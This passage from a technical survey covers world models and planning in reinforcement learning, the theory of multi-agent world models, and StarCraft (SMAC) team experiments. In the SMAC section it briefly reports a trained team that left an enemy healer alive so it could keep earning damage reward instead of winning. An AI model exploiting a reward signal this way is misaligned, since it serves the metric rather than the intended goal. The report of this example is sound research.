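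Hafner and colleagues reported a different result in 2025. On 20 simpler control tasks with a budget of a million steps, DreamerV3 matched TD-MPC2 when both received measurements of the body's joints, and beat it when both received only images. Each team thus found that its own agent did as well as the other or better. However, the two studies used different tasks and different versions of DreamerV3. The TD-MPC2 code also contained two image-processing steps that were crucial to its performance but missing from its paper. In both studies, a single set of settings worked across many bodies, but the results do not settle which way of using the model is better.

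Hansen and colleagues also trained one network of 317 million parameters to perform 80 tasks with different bodies and controls. Performance improved with larger networks and more data, whereas enlarging the original TD-MPC had often made it perform worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, and lists robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems.

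Simulated bodies can run for millions of steps, unlike real robots. Assran and colleagues ran their V-JEPA 2 planner on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. The arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, without rewards or practice on that task. Each arm worked alone at a table, and nothing else moved the objects.

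### Learning from recorded play

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in *Minecraft* using only a fixed set of recordings, so it could not correct its model by playing, as DreamerV3 does. The task was also closer to the real game than DreamerV3's, requiring more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions in a row.

Training has three phases. First, a network learns to predict video from past frames and actions. It needs only a small amount of data with recorded actions and can also learn from video without them. The second phase adds a reward predictor and a policy that imitates the recorded players. Finally, the policy improves by training on imagined rollouts that start from recorded situations, while the world model stays fixed.

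Dreamer 4 penalises its policy for straying from the imitation policy it started as, to discourage it from exploiting errors in the fixed model. It also gives the policy a description of the task, such as finding diamonds, but doesn't use that description when predicting video. Otherwise the model could learn that players who want diamonds tend to find them, and predict success whatever the policy did.

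Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning from recordings alone. It also did substantially better than VPT, an OpenAI agent trained to imitate human players, while using a hundredth of the data. Learning from recordings would be useful in team sports and commercial games, where recorded matches are plentiful and practice with a half-trained agent is expensive. But the task in this experiment had only one player.

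### How much the planning adds

We cannot tell from a high score how much planning contributed to the performance of an agent with a world model, because such agents also have large networks, stored experience and carefully tuned training. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated some of these effects by removing parts of MuZero. The eight tasks were three control tasks, the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9 by 9 board. Each version ran ten times on every task.

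MuZero uses tree search to produce the policy's training targets and to choose moves in both training games and the final test. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full MuZero.

| Where the agent used the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (targets came from looking one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose moves in training | 66.7% |
| Only to produce training targets | 68.5% |
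| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both of these and in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. An agent that trained with search and then played without it kept about 90% of its score. This helps explain how DreamerV3 can do well even though it never looks ahead while playing.

When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search to two steps ahead, the agents still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Giving a trained agent more search in the final test did not reliably improve its performance. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal amount, possibly because errors built up along longer rollouts.

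The researchers then replaced the learned model with the real game, which made predictions of the next state perfect. This improved the median by only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but there the real game also revealed information that a player could not see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

An agent could play terribly even with a perfect model. Replacing tree search with breadth-first search made scores collapse, even with the real game as the model. Breadth-first search tries every action in turn instead of following the policy's suggestions. The value function had learned from positions that the policy tends to reach, so it made large errors in other positions, and the new search picked these out. An agent therefore needs a good value function and policy as well as a good model.

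Planning did not help the agents much in new situations. After training on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes, they did slightly better in unfamiliar mazes with more search, up to about 125 simulations, but searching beyond that made them worse. Even with the real game as the model, they performed well below agents trained directly in the new mazes.

Only two of the eight tasks, Acrobot and Go, benefited strongly from search in the final test. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated planning, and note that their own tasks were mostly deterministic and fully visible. Go was the only two-player game among the eight, so its result is weak evidence that looking ahead matters more against an opponent. It is still a reason not to assume that search would help as little in matches as it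 did in the other tasks.

### Strong players with weak models

The score also doesn't show how good the model is. Lu and colleagues tested this in Pong, where errors are easy to see. The agent controls one paddle, a program built into the game controls the other, and the first side to 21 points wins, so the final score difference lies between −21 and 21.

The researchers reproduced five agents that train in imagination, stopped training their world models, and let a separate policy, trained in the real game, play inside each model for 512 steps. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's. The player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND's model, and STORM's model failed to respond properly to the player's actions. When each agent's original policy played inside its own model, the pictures looked consistent, because the policy and the model had been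 trained together and the policy rarely led the model into unfamiliar situations.

For the second test, the researchers trained a policy from scratch inside each fixed model, using that agent's usual training procedure, and then ran it in the real game.

| Agent | Original policy in real Pong | New policy trained in the fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
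| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the original agents played well and DreamerV3 was already losing, but all five new policies lost badly. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in the four agents they tested across Atari 100k. The new policies scored lower than the originals in 23 of 26 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact scores are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent result.

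Lu and colleagues suggest that the models act more like a source of extra training examples close to the agent's recent experience than like simulators. While the original policy was learning, new games kept correcting the model in the situations the policy reached next, but the new policy learned without these corrections. The researchers tested this idea by freezing the models partway through training while the policies went on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse and TWISTER got slightly worse, but Simulus did not, and STORM showed no clear pattern. Continual correction therefore explains only part of the gap.

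Another cause is the small size of the ball. In a 64 by 64 pixel image, a two-pixel ball makes up 0.05% of the picture, so a model can omit it and still reconstruct nearly everything. Lu and colleagues added a loss that averages the error over the ball's pixels alone, so omitting the ball is heavily penalized however small it is. They trained models with and without this loss on the same recorded games, then trained policies on the images the models generated. The average score rose by 5.8 to 12 points for four of the models, but STORM stayed at −21, and the best result was still only −1.0. The method also requires someone to decide in advance which objects matter, which is easy for the ball in Pong but harder for a rule of the game.

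None of the five agents searches when it acts, so these tests do not show how a planner such as MuZero or TD-MPC2 would perform with a faulty model. Replanning would limit the growth of errors, but a planner depends on the model at every move. After training, an agent that only trained in imagination can play well even if the model no longer works on its own.

### Opponents that do not learn

Several of these games contain opponents. In Pong, the program that moves the other paddle never changes its strategy, so it is part of the environment. Simulus's score of 20.8 means that it hardly ever lost a point to that program. The score doesn't measure how well it would play against a person, or against a program that adapted to where Simulus tends to send the ball.

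DMLab includes four games of laser tag against opponents that the game controls. Against one opponent, DreamerV3 scored about zero after 100 million steps. Against three, it scored 9.0 on a large map and 18.8 on a small one, compared with 10.4 and 37.1 for IMPALA with ten times as many steps. At those budgets, DreamerV3 beat IMPALA on average over all 30 tasks, but not in any of the laser tag games. The reason may be rare rewards rather than the opponents themselves, since an agent facing only one opponent seldom gets a chance to score and has little to learn from.

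Sample efficiency is easy to measure in a fixed environment. Every program plays the same game, so a higher score after the same amount of experience means better play. When two agents train against each other, the score between them measures only their relative strength, and it stays level if they improve at the same rate. Measuring their progress requires another comparison, such as a fixed set of outside opponents or an estimate of each agent's exploitability.

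## Theory: what changes when several agents act

Other learning agents make progress hard to measure. They also change what a world model has to learn and what an agent can do with the model's predictions. Most of these problems appear in games small enough to solve by hand.

### Joint actions

A world model for a single agent with ten actions has ten cases to learn in each situation. A team of five such agents has 10⁵ = 100,000 joint actions at every step, and a team of six has a million.

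A bound from Kaplowitz and colleagues shows how much data this can require. Suppose a model estimates the effect of a joint action by counting what followed it in a given situation. If there are k possible outcomes and the model has s examples, it assigns on average at most ½√((k − 1)/s) of the probability to the wrong outcomes. With two outcomes, 25 examples reduce this limit to 0.1. Reaching that limit for every action in one situation takes 250 examples for the single agent and 2.5 million for the team.

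A neural network can manage with far less data because it generalises from the joint actions it has seen to similar ones, but this relies on an assumption about which ones are similar. A factored model assumes that each part of the next state depends on only a few agents. If each enemy's survival depends on two particular units, the model needs 10 × 10 = 100 cases per enemy, or 1,000 to cover all ten possible pairs of units. If each agent affects only itself, 5 × 10 = 50 cases are enough. Either model goes wrong when an outcome depends on three units acting together.

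A model can also split the outcome into one part per agent. Suppose Ana and Ben run for a ball, and each gets there first half the time. A model that predicts the two players separately gives a 25% chance that both get there first and a 25% chance that neither does, because it treats the two results as independent. Predicting Ana's result first, and then Ben's given Ana's, avoids this error. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that this method loses nothing if the model is flexible enough. But predicting in sequence does not reduce the 100,000 joint actions, because each prediction still needs all five agents' actions as input.

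### A teammate who changes

In SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark, whether an enemy survives can depend on which target the whole team attacks. Suppose a target dies only if a tank and a drone hit it in the same step. The tank's local model takes the situation and the tank's own action as inputs, but not the drone's action. While the drone attacks half the time, the model correctly learns that an attack by the tank kills the target with probability 0.5. If the drone later attacks with probability 0.9, the true probability of a kill rises to 0.9, but the model still predicts 0.5. Retraining it on equal parts of old and new data gives 0.7, which is wrong for both the drone's old behavior and its new behavior.

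This error can change the tank's decision. Suppose a kill earns the team 10 points, and the tank could instead repair a damaged unit for 6. Under the old model, an attack is worth 5, so the tank repairs the unit, although attacking is now worth 9.

A joint model takes both units' actions as input and learns that the target dies with probability 1 if both attack and 0 otherwise. These probabilities stay the same however often the drone attacks. An environment is stationary if its transitions and rewards follow the same rules at all times, as Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) explain in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning). This game is stationary for the two units together but not for the tank alone.

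To use the joint model, the tank still needs to know how likely the drone is to attack. In centralised training, the algorithm can sample actions from the drone's current policy, so its estimate never goes out of date. During a match, the tank must predict the drone's actions itself, and its predictions can go out of date just as the local model did. The problem is worse with an unfamiliar partner or an opponent, because the training algorithm never had access to their policies.

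A planner with a perfect joint model can also fail if it saves time by improving one agent's action at a time. For five agents with ten actions each, that takes 50 evaluations per round, while checking every combination takes 100,000. Suppose the tank is repairing and the drone is waiting, for a total of 6 points. If only the tank switches to attacking, the total falls to 0, and if only the drone switches, it stays at 6. Neither switch raises the total, so the planner keeps both actions and misses the 10 points for attacking together.

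### Errors that depend on who is playing

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, connects a model's one-step errors to its errors in predicting return. Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prove a version for two opposing players. Let P be the true probabilities of each next state, Q the true expected return for each state and joint action, and V the value of each state. P̂, Q̂ and V̂ are the model's versions of these. M gives the true probabilities of moving from one state and joint action to the next when both players follow their strategies. Then

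Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γM)⁻¹(P − P̂)V̂

The term (P − P̂)V̂ is the model's error in valuing the next state. The inverse matrix equals I + γM + γ²M² + …, so it adds up these one-step errors over all steps. It weights each error by how likely the players are to encounter it in the real game and discounts later ones.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at each step, its estimate of a strategy's return is off by at most γδ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, this bound is 9.9, so a model that misplaces only 0.1% of the probability at each step could misjudge a strategy by about a tenth of the highest possible return, which is 100.

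The model's average error, M, depends on both players' strategies. Suppose Ana trains in a model built from matches in which Carla plays a drop shot on 1% of her strokes. The model misplaces 0.1% of the probability after an ordinary stroke but 30% after a drop shot, because the matches contain few examples. Against Carla, the average error is 0.4% per stroke. Against an opponent who plays drop shots half the time, the same model's average error is 15%, about 38 times as large.

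A single agent also moves outside its data when its policy changes, but it can collect new experience as it goes. An opponent decides when to change her own policy, and she has a reason to choose whatever Ana handles badly. If the data contain no drop shots, there is no theoretical guarantee that the model predicts them correctly. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that a joint model converges to the truth as data accumulate, but only for joint actions that the data-collecting policy sometimes takes.

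### Learning an equilibrium from samples

With the right data, a learned model can support good play against any opponent. Zhang and colleagues study a two-player zero-sum Markov game in which both players see the whole state. Their learner can ask a simulator for a sample outcome of any joint action in any state. It draws equally many samples for every combination, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and solves the estimated game as if it were the real one. Apart from a constant and logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs to get within ε of an equilibrium is

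S × A × B / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

where S is the number of states, and A and B are the players' numbers of actions. No method that collects its samples before knowing the rewards can do substantially better. The number grows in proportion to S, although the model has S × S × A × B entries, so the learner can find good strategies without estimating every entry accurately. (For strategies, as opposed to values, the result also requires a planning method whose answers change smoothly as the estimates change.)

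The learner finishes collecting data before it starts planning, so changes in the players' policies do not disturb the learning. It can also reuse the samples if the rewards change. The resulting strategy remains effective against any opponent because the samples include even shots that no sensible opponent would play.

This coverage takes many samples. When the rewards are known in advance, the proven minimum number of samples grows with A + B instead of A × B, and Zhang and colleagues point to a model-free method that achieves this in a related setting. With ten actions each, A × B is 100 and A + B is 20. If each side is a team of two that acts as one player, each side has 100 joint actions, so A × B is 10,000 and A + B is 200. With only one player the difference disappears, so this disadvantage of learning a full model arises only in games.

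The setting is much easier than a real match, where Ana and Ben cannot set up any state they like to try out a joint action, and neither sees everything.

### Teammates who see different things

A single agent with a partial view can condense everything it has observed into a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and plan from that. In a team, a belief about the state is not enough, because each agent's teammates act on what they have seen. Each agent therefore also has to allow for every history its teammates might have had.

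Suppose a rally has four strokes. Before each one, Ben sees the ball as either near or far, then moves forward or back. A complete plan needs an action for each of the 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 possible histories of observations, so Ben has 2³⁰ plans, or about a billion. If Ana has as many, there are about 10¹⁸ pairs of plans.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove how hard it is to find the best plan for a limited number of steps. The result dates from the early 2000s. For one agent that sees the whole state, the problem is P-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time. For one agent with a partial view, it is PSPACE-complete, which probably rules out a polynomial-time method. For a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can exist, and the worst cases probably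 take doubly exponential time.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares of a grid at random and tells each agent the coordinates of only one of them, one binary digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile type. The team loses a point unless the two answers could belong to the same correct tiling, in which neighbouring tiles match. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed on a correct tiling of the whole grid. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the game lasts about 40 steps, but the plan has to cover more than a million squares.

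Bernstein and colleagues show that adding a third agent that sees the whole state does not make the team's planning problem any easier if that agent cannot affect anything or tell the others what it sees.

Limiting how the agents affect each other does help. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete when the team's combined observations reveal the state and no agent's actions affect what happens to another agent or what that agent sees. The factored assumption that reduces the data a model needs can therefore make planning easier too. Ana and Ben do not meet these conditions, because where Ana hits the ball changes what Ben sees and has to do.

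### Hidden moves and public states

Looking ahead from a single position stops working when opponents hide their moves. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which wins and losses involving scissors count double. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose Ana chooses first and keeps her choice hidden until Carla has chosen. The table gives Ana's points.

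| Ana's choice | Value when Carla plays her equilibrium mix | Carla plays rock | Carla plays paper | Carla plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

A search that looks one move ahead and uses the equilibrium values finds that all three moves are worth 0. The values don't distinguish between the moves, so the search might always choose rock, and Carla could then win a point every round with paper. Choosing each move a third of the time is also unsafe, because Carla could then gain an average of a third of a point per round by always playing rock.

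To find the right mix, the search has to let Carla respond. If Ana plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, her average is p − 2s against rock, 2s − r against paper and 2r − 2p against scissors. Her worst average is highest when all three are 0, which means r = p = 2s, or 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The value of playing rock therefore depends on how often Ana plays it, so a single number for the position after rock is not enough. Brown, Sandholm and Amos instead give each position at the end of the search several values, one for each strategy the opponent might follow from there. The opponent must choose the same strategy in all positions that look the same to her. The last three columns of the table are values of this kind.

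Training in imagination has a related problem. A policy trained against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each could learn to play rock every time, since this earns a third of a point per round on average. It would lose every round to an opponent who switched to paper.

Sound search also has to consider situations that the agent knows it is not in. A public state is the set of all histories that fit the observations all players share. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two players who each roll two dice and hide one. Each player sees three of the dice, so six histories are possible from her view, but the public state contains 36.

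The search needs to cover all the possible situations because the opponent does not know which one is real. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) gives the example of a poker player who holds two kings. If her search covers only situations in which she holds two kings, it finds the opponent's best reply to two kings, as if the opponent could see her cards.

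ReBeL, a system built by Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, attaches probabilities to the public state to form a "public belief state". If two players each hold one hidden card from a 52-card deck, there are 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. In two-player zero-sum games, every public belief state has a single value, so an agent can search over these states much as AlphaZero searches over board positions. ReBeL provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in these games, but the guarantee does not extend to teams.

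When moves are hidden, assigning a single value to each latent state, as MuZero does, is not enough. Both the latent state and the search must account for what each player might know.

### Two teammates are not one player

Suppose Ana and Ben play against Carla. Carla secretly picks left or right, and Ana and Ben win a point if they both cover the side she picked. If they choose independently, the highest win rate they can guarantee is one quarter, which they get by each choosing left or right with equal probability.

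This pair of strategies is a team-maxmin equilibrium, which von Stengel and Koller (1997) introduced in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*. It gives the team the highest payoff it can guarantee when its members randomise independently, and it is the team's best Nash equilibrium. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) points out that other Nash equilibria can be far worse for the team. A team that has reached an equilibrium may therefore still be playing badly.

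Better coordination raises the team's payoff. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) compares teams that can never communicate, teams that can communicate only before play, and teams that can also communicate during play. If Ana and Ben agree beforehand on a secret random list of sides, they always cover the same side and win half the rounds. If a third teammate can see Carla's choice and signal it to them, they win every round. With five players covering and ten places to choose from, the payoff is 1/100,000 without communication, 1/10 with communication only before play, and 1 with communication during play.

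In team games, the order in which the two sides commit to a strategy also matters. In a two-player zero-sum game, each side can guarantee the same value whether it commits first or second. If Ana and Ben randomise independently and commit first, they can guarantee only a quarter of the points. If Carla commits first and picks each side half the time, Ana and Ben can both always cover the left and win half. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes that team games generally have such a gap between committing first and committing second.

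Teammates who can talk privately throughout a game, like poker players who secretly show each other their cards, can act as a single player, as *Team Belief DAG* (2022) explains. If they can't talk privately, a single player can stand in for the team only by forgetting what one teammate has seen whenever it is another's turn. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) uses a coordinator that forgets in this way to turn a team game into a two-player one.

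A planner that chooses joint actions for Ana and Ben as though they were one player will be too optimistic if they cannot share a random list in the real match. It will predict that they win half the rounds against Carla, but they will win only a quarter.

A computer can find an equilibrium of a zero-sum game between two individual players in polynomial time, but no efficient method is known when both sides are teams. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that the problem is PPAD-complete with two or more players on each side, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in games with arbitrary payoffs. Approximate equilibria are just as hard to find if the permitted error shrinks polynomially as the game grows.

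### Which worst cases bind in practice

Good play in a particular game may still be possible even though complexity results rule out methods that solve every game quickly. One wrong tile in a million can spoil a perfect score in the tiling puzzle, but a slightly wrong plan in a match usually loses only a few points. We can therefore infer little from the NEXP result about how well a trained team can play, even though its cause, the inability to share observations, affects every such team.

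The PPAD result is more closely related to training. Earlier work showed that some natural learning algorithms fail to converge even with two players on each side, so self-play between teams may never converge. Anagnostides and colleagues offer their proof as an explanation, but they leave open whether finding an equilibrium within a fixed margin of error is just as hard.

Teams may lose little by not communicating in many games. Celli and Gatti generated random games with two teammates and one opponent, and compared the team's payoff when it could communicate during play with its payoff when it could only agree on a plan beforehand. In games with 2,048 possible endings, the ratio between the two payoffs can exceed 45 in the worst case, but it averaged less than 2. However, the payoffs were random, so the games did not make it especially important for teammates to match each other's actions.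 The ratio was higher when players could observe less.

A model's dependence on its data matters even with a single learner, as Lu and colleagues showed in their Pong tests. When opponents or partners also learn, they can lead an agent into situations its data does not cover, even if its own policy stays the same.

Large public states limit planning at decision time, though good approximations exist for some games. Poker players have a vast number of possible strategies, but Brown, Sandholm and Amos's program beat two earlier top poker programs while letting the opponent choose among fewer than ten at each point where the search stopped. It ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Kubíček and Lisý tested much larger games, in which some public states contain more than 10¹⁸ possible states. That is too many to search directly, so their program learns a smaller version of the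 game and searches that.

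## Experiments with teams trained in imagination

Researchers have built several versions of Dreamer for teams and tested them mostly on SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark. Interpreting the results therefore requires knowing what it takes to win in SMAC.

### The StarCraft benchmark

*StarCraft II* is a strategy game in which players build armies and fight with them. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of 14 small battles, called maps, that keeps only the fighting. Each unit on one side is a separate agent, and the game controls the other side. Some maps are even, such as one where each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight hand to hand. Others need a particular tactic, such as one where six Zealots facing 24 Zerglings have to block a narrow corridor so that the Zerglings cannot surround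 them.

An agent observes units up to a distance of 9 and can attack up to a distance of 6. It receives the distance, relative position, health and type of each unit in view. It can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one, because neither appears in its observation. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, stop, or choose an enemy to attack. With 30 enemies that makes 36 actions, counting the "do nothing" action of dead units, so a team of 27 Marines has about 10⁴² joint actions. In training, the algorithm may also use the position and health of every unit on the map.

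The team shares a reward for damage, kills and victory, but papers report the win rate, the share of battles won within a time limit. A team can earn more reward without winning more often. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) built *SMAClite*, a simplified copy of SMAC, and one team they trained in it left the enemy's healer alive until last, because enemies that recovered their health could take more damage, and damage earned reward.

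For SMAC, Samvelyan and colleagues recommended pausing training every 10,000 steps to play 32 test battles, and repeating the experiment five times. A step covers about half a second of game time. Michalski and colleagues trained model-free agents for 4 million steps on most maps, or about 23 days of play. Studies of world models typically train agents for only 100,000 steps on easy maps (14 hours of play) and 200,000 to 400,000 on hard ones. Computers run the game much faster than real time, and 100,000 steps on the corridor map take less than 25 minutes. Experience in SMAC is therefore quick to collect, and the small budgets stand in for settings where it is harder to collect.

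### What the enemy does

Samvelyan and colleagues set the game's built-in AI to its "very difficult" level, but Michalski and colleagues found that the enemy units were following a single order written into each map file: march to a certain point, usually where the learning team starts, and attack anything on the way. Michalski and colleagues had thought the enemy's behaviour looked too simple for that level, so they tested it on three maps using agents that acted at random. With the random seed fixed, changing the difficulty level left the rewards identical to at least ten decimal places. Removing the AI player from the game also changed nothing.

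SMAC therefore tests coordination against opponents that follow a fixed routine. A team that always attacks the leftmost enemy first loses nothing by being predictable, because those opponents do not adapt.

It may not test much coordination either. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's own number. These policies could not see the battle, so they could learn only which actions to take at each time step. They were trained with two standard model-free methods: MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic uses every agent's information, and QMIX, which learns a value function for each agent and combines them into a value for the team. On several maps, including the one with two Stalkers and three Zealots a side, the blind MAPPO policies did as well as policies with normal observations. Only four of the 14 maps, including the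 corridor, were too hard for the blind policies of both methods.

Ellis and colleagues also point out that SMAC agents have wide fields of view, so teammates mostly see the same things. Partial observability makes teamwork hard when one agent has information that a teammate needs and cannot work out.

If a battle unfolds in nearly the same way every time, a world model only has to be accurate along that one path, much as the Pong models that Lu and colleagues tested were adequate mainly near the agent's recent play. SMACv2 draws the units and their starting positions at random for each battle, so a memorised sequence of actions fails. An optional setting also guarantees a view of each enemy only to the first agent that spots it. The leading model-free methods struggled on many of the new battles. The two comparisons of world models described below both used the original SMAC.

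### Getting teammates into the model

Each unit's outcome depends on the actions of all the units, but in battle a unit has only its own observations. Each new design handles this problem differently.

MAMBA (2022) extended DreamerV2 to teams. Every agent has a local model with the same weights, and the agents exchange information so that each one's predicted state accounts for the others. Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025), in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write that MAMBA performs well even in large teams, but that the computation needed for a joint state becomes extremely large as the number of agents grows.

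MARIE, the system in *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation Are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models*, is designed to use fewer computing resources while still accounting for teammates. It represents each agent's future as a separate sequence of discrete codes, which a transformer (a network that predicts each item in a sequence from the earlier ones) extends step by step. A second network summarises the whole team's behaviour from each agent's point of view and inserts the summary into that agent's sequence. MARIE needs much less memory than MAMBA, although the summaries still take more computing resources as the team grows. Its policies train on observations reconstructed from the codes, so they do not benefit from the memory of past events in a latent state.

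Deihim and colleagues designed their system, MATWM, to avoid pooling any information. Each agent imagines the future alone and treats its teammates as an uncertain part of its surroundings, like the other paddle in Pong. The researchers argue that in a shared rollout, an agent's latent state could absorb information that the agent will not have in battle, and that the memory needed for joint rollouts grows quickly with team size.

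When an agent imagines alone, its model has to predict what its teammates will do. MATWM adds a teammate predictor, a transformer that takes the agent's own latent history and outputs a probability for each action of each teammate. The actor and the critic receive these probabilities as extra inputs. Because teammates keep changing as they learn, the world model trains more often on recent experience than on older experience. Performance still dipped at times during training, and Deihim and colleagues suspect that the world model was temporarily falling behind the agents' changing policies.

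Removing the predictor cut the win rate from 65% to 0 on a map with eight Marines on each side, where QMIX, which uses no model, reached 60% with the same number of steps. With three Marines on each side, the win rate fell only from 83% to 65%, and in a cooperative version of Pong the agents did slightly better without the predictor. So when many units have to act together, a local model that leaves out their actions can be worse than no model.

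*Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective* (2025) introduces DIMA, which aims to make joint predictions more accurate. If the tank and the drone each independently attack half the time, the target that dies only when both attack has a 0.25 chance of dying. That chance rises to 0.5 once the model knows that the tank attacks, and to 1 once it knows that the drone does too. On average, each action the model learns makes the outcome less uncertain. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and remove it in stages. DIMA uses one to predict the next state, taking in the agents' actions one at a time. It outperformed earlier world models on two simulated robot benchmarks: MAMuJoCo, where several agents each control some of the joints of one body, and Bi-DexHands, where agents control a pair of robot hands.

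*Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control* (2026) presents DMAWM, which addresses a problem that arises when a model mixes information from several agents. Suppose a joint model predicts Ana's next latent state from everything that she and Ben know. Her imagined state may then track a ball that only Ben can see. A policy trained on such states learns to react to the ball, but in a match Ana lacks that information. DMAWM gives each agent its own module that processes only local information, and trains a shared environment module to produce imagined states that are separated by agent in the same way.

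In *Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Joint State-Action Learned Embeddings*, Wang and Meger (2026) instead feed the imagined states from rollouts into a QMIX-style network that combines the agents' values. These states give the network extra information about where the battle is heading. The network is used only in training, so the agents can still act on their own observations. Wang and Meger report consistent gains over other methods in StarCraft battles, on simulated robots and in a food-gathering game.

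### MA-JEPA step by step

MA-JEPA, by Kaplowitz and colleagues, also aims to make imagined states match the ones agents have in battle. It does not reconstruct observations.

During a battle, each agent works alone. An encoder turns its observation into an embedding e. A transformer condenses the agent's past codes z and past actions into a vector h. The posterior combines h and e to produce the current code z, which is random. The local state s is h and z together, and the actor chooses an action based on s. All agents use the same network weights, but each keeps its own history.

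Ana's next observation depends partly on what Ben does, so Kaplowitz and colleagues train a joint predictor. It takes the local states and actions of all the agents and predicts the embedding of each agent's next observation.

1. Each agent's actor picks an action from its own local state.
2. Each agent's transformer updates h using only that agent's code and action.
3. The joint predictor takes all the states and actions and predicts an embedding for each agent, together with the reward, whether the battle continues, and which units are still alive.
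4. Each agent's posterior combines its new h with the predicted embedding and produces the next z.

In the last step, the local model receives the predicted embedding in place of the embedding of a real observation. Suppose Ben smashes from behind Ana. The joint predictor takes his action as an input, so it can predict what she will observe, a ball flying past her. Her local model processes this as it would a real glimpse of the ball. Ben's action affects her state only through what she would have seen, so her actor trains on the same kind of state it will have in a match. Dreamer, by contrast, samples its imagined states from the prior.

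The scheme works only if predicted embeddings resemble real ones. One training loss compares each prediction with the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and another with the output of the encoder itself. Further losses penalize differences between the codes that the posterior produces from the predicted and the real embedding. To prevent collapse, MA-JEPA uses the same kind of penalty as LeWorldModel. Kaplowitz and colleagues acknowledge that matching individual embeddings does not guarantee that real and imagined embeddings have the same overall distribution, so some information could still leak between teammates.

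Rollouts last five steps, or about two and a half seconds of game time. The actor learns from them with PPO's update rule, while a critic estimates expected future reward from every agent's local state. In battle, the agents act without the critic or the joint predictor.

We cannot tell from the experiments by Kaplowitz and colleagues whether using predicted embeddings or omitting reconstruction helps, or which matters more, because every version of their system did both. Their ablations varied only whether the joint predictor's errors also adjust the local models. Across three maps, the full system won 77.0% of battles on average, and the version without this adjustment won 73.9%.

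### Win rates

Deihim and colleagues compared MATWM with MARIE, MAMBA, an earlier world model called MBVD, and three model-free methods on 12 SMAC maps. Nine easier maps had a budget of 50,000 steps, and three hard ones had 200,000. Each method trained four times on each map, and the researchers took the median win rate over 50 test battles. The averages across the maps were:

| Method | Uses a world model | Average win rate |
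|---|---|---|
| MATWM | Yes | 61.1% |
| MARIE | Yes | 57.1% |
| MAMBA | Yes | 45.4% |
| QPLEX | No | 24.3% |
| QMIX | No | 20.7% |
| MBVD | Yes | 17.3% |
| MAPPO | No | 17.1% |

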